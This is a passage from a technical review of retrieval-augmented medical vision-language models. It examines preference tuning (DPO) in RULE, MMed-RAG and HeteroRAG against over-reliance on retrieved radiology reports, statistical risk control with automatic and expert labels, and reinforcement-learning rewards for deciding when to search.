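Wrong labels affect conformal prediction in a similar way. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on labels from one annotator, who disagreed with the majority on about 5% of everyday pictures. The sets of possible labels contained the majority's label 93% of the time, above the 90% target. But the rate fell in simulations where rare classes were mislabeled as the most common one. The researchers note that this pattern is not unusual in medicine, where annotators may mark a rare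 abnormal case as normal. A radiology report that misses a finding has the same effect.

### Automatic labels and a smaller expert set

The argument for automatic labels is that they are cheaper and easier to produce in large numbers. RULE's three test sets contain 10,328 questions, far more than a hospital could easily ask radiologists to answer. Strict limits, guarantees for groups of patients and recalibration after each change to the archive all require many labels. Expert labels are slow to collect. For example, Wei and colleagues gathered 3,000 readings to produce a benchmark of 200 studies.

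But more automatic labels only make the estimate of the labelled error rate more precise, and do not reduce the gap between labelled and true errors. A few hundred expert labels can measure that gap. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of label in this way:

$$\hat R = \text{automatic rate on the large set} + (\text{expert rate} - \text{automatic rate on the small set})$$

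Suppose the automatic labels give an error rate of 8% on 10,000 answers. On 200 other answers they give 7%, but radiologists find 12%. Adding this 5-point difference to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 13%. The corrected estimate is right on average, however poor the automatic labels are, if both sets of answers are random samples from the same population. Poor labels make the estimate less precise, so the upper bound on the risk is higher.

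The gain depends on the quality of the automatic labels. Suppose radiologists check 200 answers and find 14 wrong (7.0%). With δ = 0.10, this error rate is just low enough to certify a 10% limit by the exact binomial test, without any automatic labels. Now add 10,000 answers labelled by an automatic judge that detects 85% of wrong answers and marks 5% of correct ones as wrong. With the test of Feng and colleagues, the hospital could certify the limit if the estimated true error rate were at most 7.2%, barely higher than the 7.0% allowed without the judge. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's error rates on only 200 answers. With a judge that detects 95% of wrong answers and marks 1% of correct ones as wrong, the hospital could certify the limit with an estimate as high as 8.7%.

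Kontogeorgis and colleagues suggest using automatic metrics for development and monitoring, and smaller expert-labeled sets to check that the metrics still agree with radiologists. This seems reasonable, but the amount of expert work depends on the task. For yes/no questions, a radiologist can answer each question once from the image, and the hospital can use that answer to score the model at every value of $k$. Written reports take more work to check because a radiologist has to read new drafts for each new setting.

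## Preference tuning against over-reliance on retrieved reports

Preference tuning changes the model itself, whereas statistical tests only measure how often it is wrong. With tests alone, a hospital whose model is misled by retrieved reports can only retrieve fewer reports or accept fewer answers. RULE uses preference tuning to reduce the model's over-reliance, which caused about half of its errors with retrieved reports.

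Newer models still have this problem. *MC-CXR* (2026) tested ten vision-language models on chest X-rays with misleading text in the prompt. A falsified preliminary note changed 78.1% of the answers that the models had got right from the image alone, and a falsified earlier report changed 60.9%. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), clinical histories from patients with the opposite diagnosis turned about one third to two thirds of correct answers into errors. In both studies the text appeared to describe the patient in the image, so relying on it was more justified than relying on reports about other patients.

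### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs.

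Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$. DPO uses two copies of the model. One copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays frozen in its starting state, while training adjusts the other, $\pi_\theta$. The loss for one example is

$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\log q(y_w) - \log q(y_l)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

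The ratio $q(y)$ is an answer's current probability divided by its probability before training. Its logarithm starts at zero, rises if the answer becomes more likely and falls if it becomes less likely. The margin $m$ therefore measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the other one. The function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ converts the margin into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when that number is close to 1.

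The formula follows from the older method's objective, which is to maximise the reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the frozen model. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the best model for this objective is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. It is hard to compute $Z(x)$, but it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Rafailov and colleagues then assume that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma$ of the difference in rewards. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

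### One training step on a yes/no question

Suppose a patient has no pleural effusion but the retrieved reports mention one. Asked whether there is an effusion, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70% and "No" 30%. The preferred answer is "No". The two copies of the model are still identical, so $q$ is 1 for both answers, the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

The gradient of the loss is

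$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the model in the opposite direction, which raises the probability of "No" relative to "Yes". The weight $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5, so with β = 0.1 the bracket is initially multiplied by 0.05. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the model has already learned have less influence.

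Suppose the step acts directly on the two scores from which the model calculates its probabilities, with a step size of 2. The score for "No" rises by 0.1 and the score for "Yes" falls by 0.1, which raises the probability of "No" from 30% to 34%. After five such steps, the model would answer "No". Real training adjusts parameters that the model uses for every question, so a step on this question also affects its answers to others.

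Training keeps pushing towards "No" after the answer has changed, and β determines for how long. The weight halves when the margin reaches $\log 3$. With β = 1, this happens when the odds of "No" have tripled, at a probability of 56%. With β = 0.1, the odds must grow by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, which puts the probability of "No" above 99.99%. A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the frozen one. Xia and colleagues do not give the value of β they used.

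In this example, "No" gains whatever "Yes" loses. But a real model chooses among thousands of tokens, and the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so both can become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Other spellings such as "yes" gained the most, which would be harmless in RULE. The effect is stronger when the model represents the two answers similarly, so it is more worrying for long reports that differ in only one finding.

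### How RULE collects its pairs

Xia and colleagues generate questions from reports that they did not use to train the retriever. They ask the model each question with and without retrieved reports, and keep the questions it answers correctly without the reports but incorrectly with them. For each of these questions, the true answer is preferred over the answer the model gave with the reports. For yes/no questions, the true answer matches the model's answer without the reports.

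This gave 1,579 pairs for IU-Xray, 2,259 for Harvard-FairVLMed and 1,106 for MIMIC-CXR. Xia and colleagues then trained LLaVA-Med-1.5 on the pairs with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Training took about four hours on four graphics cards.

As printed, RULE's algorithm stores each pair with the image but without the question or the retrieved reports. The training prompt has to include the reports, because the model already answers all of these questions correctly without them. Xia and colleagues write elsewhere that the model learns from questions that include retrieved reports, so the omission is probably a notation error.

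Yan, Liu and Ling (2025) point out in *RPO* that $Z(x)$ does not cancel if one answer's prompt contains retrieved text and the other's does not. Using the same prompt for both solves this, but the preferred answer may then start with a very low probability. Yan and colleagues argue that the penalty for moving away from the frozen model can keep its probability below that of the wrong answer, especially since the frozen model relies too much on retrieval. This seems a smaller concern for yes/no questions, where the correct answer is one of only two plausible replies.

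### What tuning alone achieved

Tuning reduced the error rate by an average of 42.9% and the over-reliance ratio by 47.3%, both in relative terms. The mean error rate over the three datasets fell from 29.8% to 17.0% with ordinary retrieval, and over-reliance fell from about 51% of errors to about 27%. Multiplying these figures suggests that over-reliance caused errors in about 15% of all answers before tuning and 5% after it. Other errors fell much less, from about 14% of answers to 12%.

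Xia and colleagues also tested different kinds of training pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training pairs | IU-Xray | Harvard-FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 84.07 | 84.81 | 80.14 |
| Image captions | 81.61 | 67.49 | 77.42 |
| Mixture of both | 76.33 | 67.96 | 78.99 |

Question–answer pairs worked best on all three datasets. Xia and colleagues suggest that training on captions only pushes the model's answers away from the retrieved text, while training on questions helps it balance the two sources. A simpler explanation is that question–answer pairs more closely match the test, which consists of yes/no questions. Oddly, the mixture did worse than captions alone on IU-Xray. Xia and colleagues do not report how many pairs of each kind they used, so differences in quantity may have contributed to these results.

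The older LLaVA-Med-1.0 gained too, by 16.7% on average. *HeteroRAG* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested RULE on Lingshu-7B, a newer and stronger medical model, and gave every method it compared the same archive. Compared with the original model without retrieval, accuracy changed by only +0.4, +0.7 and −0.3 points on three sets of radiology questions, but rose by 4.6 to 11.1 points on three sets of pathology questions. The comparison does not separate the effect of tuning from that of the choice of $k$, but it suggests that the large radiology gains reported in RULE depended partly on a weak starting model.

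Xia and colleagues also show attention maps, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each part of its input, for one randomly selected case. After tuning, the model put less weight on the retrieved reports and more on the question. This illustrates what tuning can do, but one case cannot establish how the model usually behaves. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives another reason for caution, citing 2025 work in which parts of a language model's attention mechanism switched between favouring the prompt and memorised knowledge when the degree of conflict between the two changed slightly.

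### Better judgement or plain distrust

All of RULE's preference pairs come from questions where the reports misled the model. Yet on the IU-Xray test questions, retrieval corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong. A model could reduce its loss on every pair by giving less weight to reports regardless of their content, but it would then also lose the corrections.

The fall in over-reliance does not rule out that tuning only taught the model to ignore reports, because a model that ignored them completely would have no over-reliance. In that case, however, its accuracy would have returned to the level without retrieval. The table compares the tuned model's accuracy with that level and with two other reference points.

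| Accuracy (%) | IU-Xray | Harvard-FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every question | 73 ("No") | 84–86 ("Yes") | about 62 ("Yes") |
| Untuned, no retrieval | 75.5 | 63.0 | 75.8 |
| Untuned, best possible choice between answers with and without reports | 88.0 | 82.2 | 86.5 |
| Tuned, with retrieval | 84.1 | 84.8 | 80.1 |

The third row adds the answers that retrieval spoiled to the accuracy with retrieval, so it rests on the same assumptions as the earlier estimates of spoiled answers. The first row follows from scores in RULE. If $A$ is accuracy, $P$ precision and $R$ recall, the share of questions whose true answer is "Yes" is

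$$\frac{1-A}{(1-R) + R\,(1-P)/P}$$

The tuned model did better on all three datasets than the untuned model run without retrieval, so it learned more than just to ignore reports. It may have kept using the helpful ones, become better at answering this type of question from the image, or learned how often the answer is "Yes".

On Harvard-FairVLMed, the last explanation could account for the whole gain. Always answering "Yes" would score about the same as the tuned model's 84.8%. That score also exceeds 82.2%, the most the model could have achieved by choosing perfectly between its two original answers, so better judgement about when to trust the reports cannot fully explain the result. On the other two datasets, the tuned model clearly beats a constant answer.

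DPO does not prevent this kind of shortcut. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *MedAlign* that if a model's answer probabilities do not depend on the image, its implicit reward is the same for any two images. The standard loss then does not penalise the model for ignoring the scan.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run the tuned model with and without reports. If it scored about 84% on IU-Xray either way, the reports would add nothing to its accuracy. If it scored 75% without them and 84% with them, it would still be using them. Researchers should also take the questions that the untuned model answered correctly only with reports, and count how many the tuned model still gets right with the same reports. If tuning made the model better at telling when to use a report, it would keep most of these corrections while reports spoiled fewer of its answers. If tuning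 only made the model use reports less, both numbers would fall. The set of questions should be fixed in advance because tuning can also change the model's answers without reports.

RULE reports neither measurement. It gives the tuned model's accuracy only with retrieval and does not count the helpful corrections that survive tuning.

*HeteroRAG* shows that such checks are practical. Its measures include how often the model stays wrong when given retrieved text and how often that text turns a right answer into a wrong one. Both rates fell after tuning on a wider range of pairs. When Chen and colleagues removed retrieval from the tuned system, accuracy on a set of radiology questions fell from 80.42% to 74.33%, close to the original model's 74.92%, so the gain there depended on the retrieved text.

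### Evidence from text-only models

In *KnowPO*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on one-sided pairs. They trained language models on pairs that favour using a relevant document and pairs that favour ignoring irrelevant ones, and varied the ratio between the two from 1:5 to 5:1. As the share of "ignore" pairs grew, the model resisted irrelevant text better but used relevant text less. They chose a ratio of 1:1. RULE has only pairs that favour rejecting the retrieved answer, a more one-sided mix than any they tested.

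The comparison is imperfect because RULE's reports are misleading rather than irrelevant. *KnowPO* also counts following a relevant document as a success even when the document is false. That would be the wrong goal in radiology, where a report can be relevant to the question and still describe a finding the patient does not have.

Answer length also had a large effect. In *KnowPO*, the preferred answers were at first often longer than the dispreferred ones. Correcting for this raised the share of answers that followed the relevant document from 54.5% to 80.6% on one test. A similar imbalance might help explain why captions worked less well than one-word answers in RULE, although Xia and colleagues do not report the lengths.

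Research since 2025 has mostly found that no fixed preference for one source of information works well. *Task Matters* (2025) concludes that either blindly following the prompt or trusting only memorised knowledge can be harmful, depending on the task. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes some contradictory results in earlier work to the quality of the evidence. Models kept their memorised answer 47% of the time when researchers had only swapped a name in a passage, but followed the text 96% of the time when it was fluent and written to contradict them. Retrieved radiology reports are probably closer to the second kind of text, because they are fluent and professionally written.

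*When Context Misleads* (2026) found a similar trade-off with a method that adjusts the model's token probabilities as it writes. Stronger adjustment helped the model resist misleading text but made it less faithful to text it was supposed to follow.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, testing seven techniques on 11 language models with relevant, conflicting and irrelevant passages. None of the techniques was preference tuning, but one was supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of contexts. On the two more realistic datasets, losses with one type of passage largely cancelled gains with another. For example, after fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 followed relevant Wikipedia passages 74.2% of the time but kept its own answer only 46.3% of the time when the passage was irrelevant. With a technique designed to resist irrelevant text, the figures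 were 65.9% and 57.6%. With several techniques, models followed conflicting statements almost perfectly in a simple synthetic test but did not improve comparably on realistic passages.

Including helpful cases may not be enough. Yan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on pairs of both kinds, using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Accuracy with ordinary retrieval rose on three of four datasets, but when every retrieved passage was wrong, it rose only from 18.6% to 19.3%. *RPO* adds a loss term that raises the probability of the retrieved text itself when the text led to the right answer and lowers it when the text misled the model. This increased accuracy with wrong passages to 23.5%. These scores are low partly because a model that ignores the wrong passages can only use facts it already knows. Similarly, a medical model that rejects a misleading report still has to read the scan correctly.

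## Preference tuning for use of the image and of helpful reports

RULE's training pairs cover only cases in which retrieved reports misled the model. MMed-RAG (Xia et al., ICLR 2025) added pairs in which the reports helped, and pairs meant to stop the model from answering without using the image. Later systems applied the same idea to medical literature or trained the model to decide when to search.

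### Three kinds of training pair

The table gives an example of each kind. In all three, the question is whether the patient has a certain finding.

| Kind of pair | Situation | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | The patient has an effusion, and the retrieved reports mention one. The model answers "Yes" with the patient's X-ray and also with an unrelated, noisy image. | "Yes" with the X-ray | "Yes" with the noisy image |
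| Helpful report | The heart is enlarged. The model answers "No" from the X-ray alone and "Yes" with the reports. | "Yes" | "No" |
| Misleading report | There is no nodule. The model answers "No" from the X-ray alone and "Yes" with the reports. | "No" | "Yes" |

Misleading-report pairs are the ones RULE already used. To make the noisy image for an image pair, the retriever finds the image $x'$ that is least similar to the patient's, and the system mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

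$$x^* = \sqrt{\xi}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\xi}\,\varepsilon$$

The constant $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1, and the resulting image is almost pure noise. The method description also requires the model to answer wrongly when it gets the noisy image without reports, which shows that the right answer came from the reports. The printed algorithm omits this condition. Without it, the pairs would include questions that the model can answer correctly without the reports or a clear image.

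These pairs are fairly balanced between following reports and rejecting them, unlike RULE's. For radiology, Xia and colleagues collected 1,989 helpful-report pairs, 1,235 misleading-report pairs and 1,612 image pairs. For ophthalmology, the numbers were 1,030, 1,135 and 1,082. A model that distrusted all reports would therefore do badly on a large share of the training data.

The algorithm stores the helpful-report and misleading-report pairs without the reports, as RULE's does, although the theoretical analysis includes the reports in the prompt. This matters for the helpful-report pairs, because training with the reports in the prompt reinforces an answer the model already gives, while training without them teaches the model to give the right answer from the image alone. That is useful, but it doesn't teach the model how to use a report.

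### How the noisy image enters the loss

MMed-RAG uses the DPO loss with one change. The preferred answer is scored with the ordinary input $x$ and the dispreferred one with the altered input $x^*$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\log q(y_w \mid x) - \log q(y_l \mid x^*)\big]$$

As before, $q$ is an answer's current probability divided by its probability before training, here with the input written out. In an image pair, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the same answer, so the loss falls when that answer becomes more likely with the real image or less likely with the noisy one. The other two kinds of pair have no altered image and presumably use the ordinary loss.

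The model probably learns mostly from the noisy image in each pair. Suppose it gives "Yes" a probability of 90% with the real X-ray and 80% with the noise. Raising the 90% to 99% adds only 0.10 to the difference between the two logarithms, while halving the 80% adds 0.69. The model could achieve the second change by learning to recognise noise and stop copying when it sees it, which would not help it read a real X-ray. It also isn't clear what the model should answer to a noisy image, since "No" is no better supported than "Yes".

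The change also breaks the derivation of DPO, because $Z(x)$ does not cancel when the two prompts contain different images. The loss can still work as a training signal, but it no longer follows from a model of which answers people prefer.

### What the two theorems claim

Xia and colleagues support the method with two theorems about the "weight" of an input, which measures how strongly the answer's log-probability responds to a small change in that input. For the image $x_v$ it is

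$$\mathrm{wt}(x_v, \pi) = E_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_v}\log \pi(y \mid x)\Big)^2\Big]$$

The first theorem states that training on image pairs increases the weight of the image if the starting model gives it a low enough weight. The second states that training on the pairs about reports increases the weight of retrieved text that leads to the right answer and decreases the weight of text that leads to a wrong one, if the first weight starts low enough and the second starts high enough.

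Both theorems also assume that training reaches the best possible solution and that the family of models is large enough to contain it, but Xia and colleagues adjust only a small set of added parameters on a few thousand pairs. The proofs assume that the model assigns a joint probability to image and answer, but LLaVA-Med only gives the probability of an answer for a given image. The thresholds for "low enough" and "high enough" depend on distributions that nobody knows for a real model, and Xia and colleagues do not estimate them.

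In the main text, the analysed loss has the real image in both terms. For an image pair, the two terms would then cancel and training would have no effect. The proof uses separate images, so this is probably a misprint.

Even if the assumptions held, a larger weight would not mean better use of the image. Xia and colleagues work out a simple case in which the answer is a number that depends linearly on the image. If the starting coefficient is $\theta_0$, and the coefficients that describe the preferred and dispreferred data are $b_w$ and $b_l$, the tuned coefficient is

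$$\theta = \theta_0 + \frac{b_w - b_l}{\beta}$$

and the weight is $\theta^2$. Take $\theta_0$ = 0.2, $b_w$ = 0.8 and $b_l$ = 0.3. With β = 1, the coefficient rises to 0.7, close to the 0.8 of the preferred data. With β = 0.1, it rises to 5.2. The weight has gone up in both cases, as the theorem promises, but the second model reacts far too strongly to the image. The theorems are best read as an argument that the pairs push in the intended direction.

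### Accuracy compared with RULE

The table shows percent accuracy on yes/no questions. Quilt-1M and PMC-OA contain pathology images. The second row shows the best of five decoding methods. These methods use no retrieval and change how the untrained model turns its probabilities into words.

| System | IU-Xray | MIMIC-CXR | Harvard-FairVLMed | Quilt-1M | PMC-OA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | 75.47 | 75.79 | 63.03 | 62.80 | 59.28 |
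| Best decoding method | 78.00 | 81.56 | 82.54 | 64.72 | 58.61 |
| RULE | 87.84 | 83.92 | 87.12 | 68.97 | 61.41 |
| MMed-RAG | 89.54 | 83.57 | 87.94 | 72.95 | 64.54 |

MMed-RAG and RULE score nearly the same on the first three datasets. Two equally good systems tested on separate samples of this size would typically differ by 0.7 to 0.9 points by chance, and by more if errors cluster by image. The pathology gains of three to four points are more convincing.

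Changing only the decoding method can produce much of the gain over the baseline. On Harvard-FairVLMed, always choosing the most probable token raised accuracy by almost 20 points, without any retrieval or training. On MIMIC-CXR, MMed-RAG leads the starting model by 7.8 points but leads beam search, which compares several possible continuations, by only 2.0.

Much of the remaining gain comes from retrieval. On IU-Xray, MMed-RAG's retriever alone raised accuracy from 75.47% to 84.82%, so tuning and truncating the report list together added 4.7 points. The untuned system of Jimenez-Pano and colleagues, which uses a combined search, beat MMed-RAG on Harvard-FairVLMed (90.72% against 87.94%) but not on the other two datasets. In their comparison table, they describe the RULE and MMed-RAG scores as results without preference tuning, but these match the scores of the full, tuned systems, so their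 untuned system compares better than they realised.

The abstract of MMed-RAG reports an average improvement of 43.8% in factual accuracy, which is the mean of relative improvements of 18.5% on questions and 69.1% on written reports. The 69.1% figure comes from three measures of shared wording, BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which don't always rank methods the same way. On MIMIC-CXR, MMed-RAG scored higher than RULE on BLEU (23.25 against 18.61) but lower on ROUGE-L (12.34 against 15.96).

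Xia and colleagues also tested the system on microscopy images from a different collection, where accuracy rose from 59.65% to 62.88%. This gain is smaller than most in the table, but it is evidence that the method's benefit is not limited to one dataset.

### Copying and over-reliance after tuning

On Harvard-FairVLMed, the copying rate in the noisy-image test fell from 55.08% to 28.19%, and the over-reliance ratio fell from 43.31% to 8.38%.

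The copying test uses the same kind of noisy image as the training pairs, so the result shows only that the model learned what the pairs taught, not that it would resist copying when given a clear X-ray of the wrong patient. A harder test would swap in a real image with the opposite finding, as Zafar and colleagues did in a test without retrieval.

If over-reliance is measured as a share of errors, as the appendix defines it, errors caused by reports fell from about 15% of all answers to about 1%, using the untuned accuracy from RULE. Other errors fell from about 19% to 11%. As with RULE, part of the change could come from answering "Yes" more often, since always answering "Yes" would score 84% to 86% on this dataset. MMed-RAG scores higher than that, and its AUROC of 80.81% (up from 63.05%) shows that it can tell positive cases from negative ones to some extent.

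### What each kind of pair contributes

Xia and colleagues tuned the model on each of the three kinds alone and on every combination to separate their effects. The scores below average accuracy, F1 and AUROC, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies above. For example, MMed-RAG has an accuracy of 89.54% on IU-Xray but a score of 85.80.

| Training pairs | IU-Xray | Harvard-FairVLMed |
|---|---|---|
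| No retrieval, no tuning | 68.99 | 66.63 |
| Retrieval and truncation, no tuning | 79.56 | 75.74 |
| Image | 80.19 | 79.42 |
| Helpful report | 80.27 | 79.35 |
| Misleading report | 81.30 | 80.07 |
| Image and helpful report | 82.58 | 82.08 |
| Image and misleading report | 82.96 | 82.87 |
| Helpful and misleading report | 83.61 | 83.89 |
| All three | 85.58 | 87.02 |

Each kind alone adds between 0.6 and 1.7 points on IU-Xray and about four on Harvard-FairVLMed, measured against the second row. The gain looks larger, at 11 to 13 points, when Xia and colleagues compare it with the model without retrieval. Their tuned models presumably use retrieval and truncation, since the last row almost matches the full system, so the larger gain includes the effect of both.

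The three kinds of pairs are supposed to correct different faults, yet their effects are surprisingly similar. One explanation is that all three help simply by giving the model practice on yes/no questions from the same datasets. Combining kinds also doubles or triples the number of training pairs, and the paper doesn't compare this with training on an equal number of pairs of one kind. According to the appendix text, the best combination of two is image and misleading-report pairs, but in the table the combination of the two kinds about reports scores higher on both datasets.

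The ablation also leaves open whether helpful-report pairs preserve more of retrieval's corrections.

### HeteroRAG: reports and documents together

Reports about other patients can suggest what a finding looks like, but they seldom explain it. HeteroRAG, which Chen and colleagues introduced in August 2025, also searches medical literature. Its archive, MedAtlas, has about 1.1 million image–report pairs for radiology, 112,000 for ophthalmology and 1.5 million for pathology. It also holds 48 million passages from research articles, 30 million from Wikipedia, 14 million from medical books and 658,000 from clinical guidelines, plus a graph of 1.7 million medical terms.

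An image can't be used directly to search a textbook, so a second model takes the image and question and writes a separate query for each collection. Chen and colleagues trained it on queries whose results supported the known answer. A larger medical model, Lingshu-32B, judged whether the results supported the answer, and it agreed with human experts on 83.6% of a sample of 500.

The preference pairs follow MMed-RAG's three kinds with some changes:

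- Chen and colleagues build helpful and misleading pairs separately for reports, for documents and for both together. To see whether the reports helped, they remove the reports, keep the documents, and check whether the answer becomes wrong.
- Both answers in these pairs have the same prompt, with all the retrieved text in it. This removes the ambiguity in MMed-RAG.
- The altered image in an image pair is a real image of the same type, without added noise, so the model can't rely on recognising noise.

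The prompt also tells the model to use other patients' reports only for reference and comparison, and not as a basis for diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Lingshu-7B with the same archive and image-to-report retriever. The table gives accuracy in percent. FactMM-RAG, an earlier system, uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning on questions with retrieved reports, without preference pairs.

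| Test | Lingshu-7B | RULE | MMed-RAG | FactMM-RAG | HeteroRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 72.79 | 73.16 | 75.74 | 76.84 | 81.99 |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 83.65 | 84.38 | 86.06 | 83.89 | 87.50 |
| OMVQA-Rad (radiology) | 74.92 | 74.67 | 76.33 | 75.58 | 80.42 |
| DME-VQA (eye) | 81.92 | 82.61 | 80.70 | 81.92 | 88.56 |
| OMVQA-Oph (eye) | 80.83 | 79.50 | 79.08 | 81.50 | 86.00 |
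| PathMMU (pathology) | 57.36 | 65.72 | 68.06 | 73.58 | 75.59 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 77.38 | 81.95 | 85.67 | 91.98 | 90.83 |
| Quilt-VQA (pathology) | 49.27 | 60.35 | 67.35 | 69.68 | 72.89 |

MMed-RAG beat RULE on six of the eight tests, which is better evidence for the additional pairs than the near tie in Xia and colleagues' own results. But some of the margins are small, such as seven questions each on VQA-RAD and SLAKE.

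Supervised fine-tuning did better than MMed-RAG on six of the eight tests, which weakens the argument that preference pairs are necessary. The simplest explanation is that any training with reports in the prompt teaches a model a good deal about using them.

HeteroRAG was the most accurate system in the table on seven tests, but the ablations suggest that much of this accuracy came from the documents. Removing them lowered accuracy on OMVQA-Rad from 80.42% to 74.17%, and removing the reports lowered it to 75.08%. Replacing the query writer with a plain similarity search gave 75.67%, barely above the original model. Finding the right passages therefore mattered at least as much as training the model to use them.

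Without retrieval, the tuned model's accuracy fell to 80.58% on OMVQA-Oph and 49.85% on Quilt-VQA, close to the original model's accuracy, as it did on OMVQA-Rad. The tuning therefore did not teach the model to ignore retrieved text or noticeably improve its reading of the image. Quilt-VQA is unusual because a different decoding method alone raised the original model's accuracy from 49.27% to 66.76%.

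Chen and colleagues then used Lingshu-32B to sort the remaining errors. It attributed 63% to a failure to combine evidence that was clearly present in the text and the image, 29% to missing evidence in the retrieved text, and 6% to limits in reading the image. The 6% figure seems too low given how poorly medical models read images in other tests. Lingshu-32B is also a medical model, and it was given the right answer before it rated how clear the image was.

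### Learning when to search

RULE, MMed-RAG and HeteroRAG retrieve text for every question. Since 2025, researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train medical models that decide during their reasoning whether to search and what to search for. *Patho-AgenticRAG* (2025) does this for pathology. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) describe Med-RwR, a system for several kinds of medical image, in *Proactive Reasoning-with-Retrieval Framework for Medical Multimodal Large Language Models*.

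Med-RwR writes out its reasoning and can stop to send a query to a store of medical knowledge. In training, it makes several attempts at each question, and the learning algorithm favours the attempts that earn more than the group's average. The reward has four parts:

| Part | What earns it | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 1 for showing its reasoning, and 1 more if it searched and answered correctly | 1 |
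| Accuracy | 1 for the correct answer | 5 |
| Query | Medical terms shared with the reference answer, and similarity between query and image | 0.4 |
| Confidence gain | $\log(p_{\text{with}}/p_{\text{without}})$ | 5 |

Here $p_{\text{with}}$ and $p_{\text{without}}$ are the probabilities of the correct answer with and without the retrieved text. A search that raises this probability from 50% to 80% gains 2.35 points, and one that lowers it from 80% to 40% loses 3.47 points. The confidence gain has much the same role as MMed-RAG's helpful-report and misleading-report pairs, but it measures the size of the effect and applies even when the answer doesn't change.

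Med-RwR's reward gives the model little reason to skip a search, so the model mainly learns what to search for. If two attempts both answer correctly and only one searches, the one that searched earns an extra format point. Its reward is therefore higher unless the search cut the correct answer's probability by more than about 18%. The query part of the reward further favours searching.

Wang and colleagues used all four rewards to raise accuracy on the medical part of the MMMU benchmark from 56.5% to 65.5%, and on a new set of heart ultrasound questions from 40.4% to 51.1%. With only the format and accuracy rewards, the scores were 60.0% and 45.3%, so the rewards for useful searches accounted for more than half of each gain.

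After training, Med-RwR also looks up similar images and their captions whenever its confidence is below 80%. This raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points and average confidence in the uncertain cases by 12 to 21 points. The accuracy figures cover all questions, so they don't show whether accuracy in the uncertain cases rose as much as confidence did. Idoko and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, since reports from patients with similar images often introduced false findings.

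Outside medicine, researchers have proposed rewards that discourage unnecessary searches. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lowers the reward for a search only if the model can answer the question without it. A penalty on every search would also discourage necessary ones. *MetaRAG* (2026) instead compares, at each step, the model's confidence that it can already answer with its decision to search or answer. Searching while confident counts as searching too much, and answering while in doubt counts as searching too little.

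Both ideas would suit retrieval of radiology reports, where an unnecessary search can waste time and make a correct answer wrong. But the second idea relies on the model's own judgement of whether it can answer, and the confidence scores of medical models often predict this poorly.

A model can also make this decision without special training. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for text-only exam questions in which a general model reads pages of medical articles as images and either answers or writes a new query, up to three times. It answered 61.4% of questions after one round. Allowing more rounds raised average accuracy by 1.5 points, and keeping notes between rounds added another point. On one benchmark, the second round corrected about 7.6% of the errors left by the first, and the third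 only about 2.5%. About 15% of the final errors arose because a rewritten query drifted off topic.

More recent work trains medical models to gather evidence from the patient's own image. MedPACT, from *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026), learns when and where to inspect the image more closely and when to answer. Its reward for each look at the image reflects both how well the look immediately supports the answer and how much it improves later decisions. *X-Ragent* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to use tools on chest X-rays. Accuracy rose by 16.6 points, to 71.7%, on a benchmark not used in training, but did not change on one set of 115 questions. If medical models struggle mainly with reading the scan, rewarding closer inspection addresses the problem more directly than rewarding better search.

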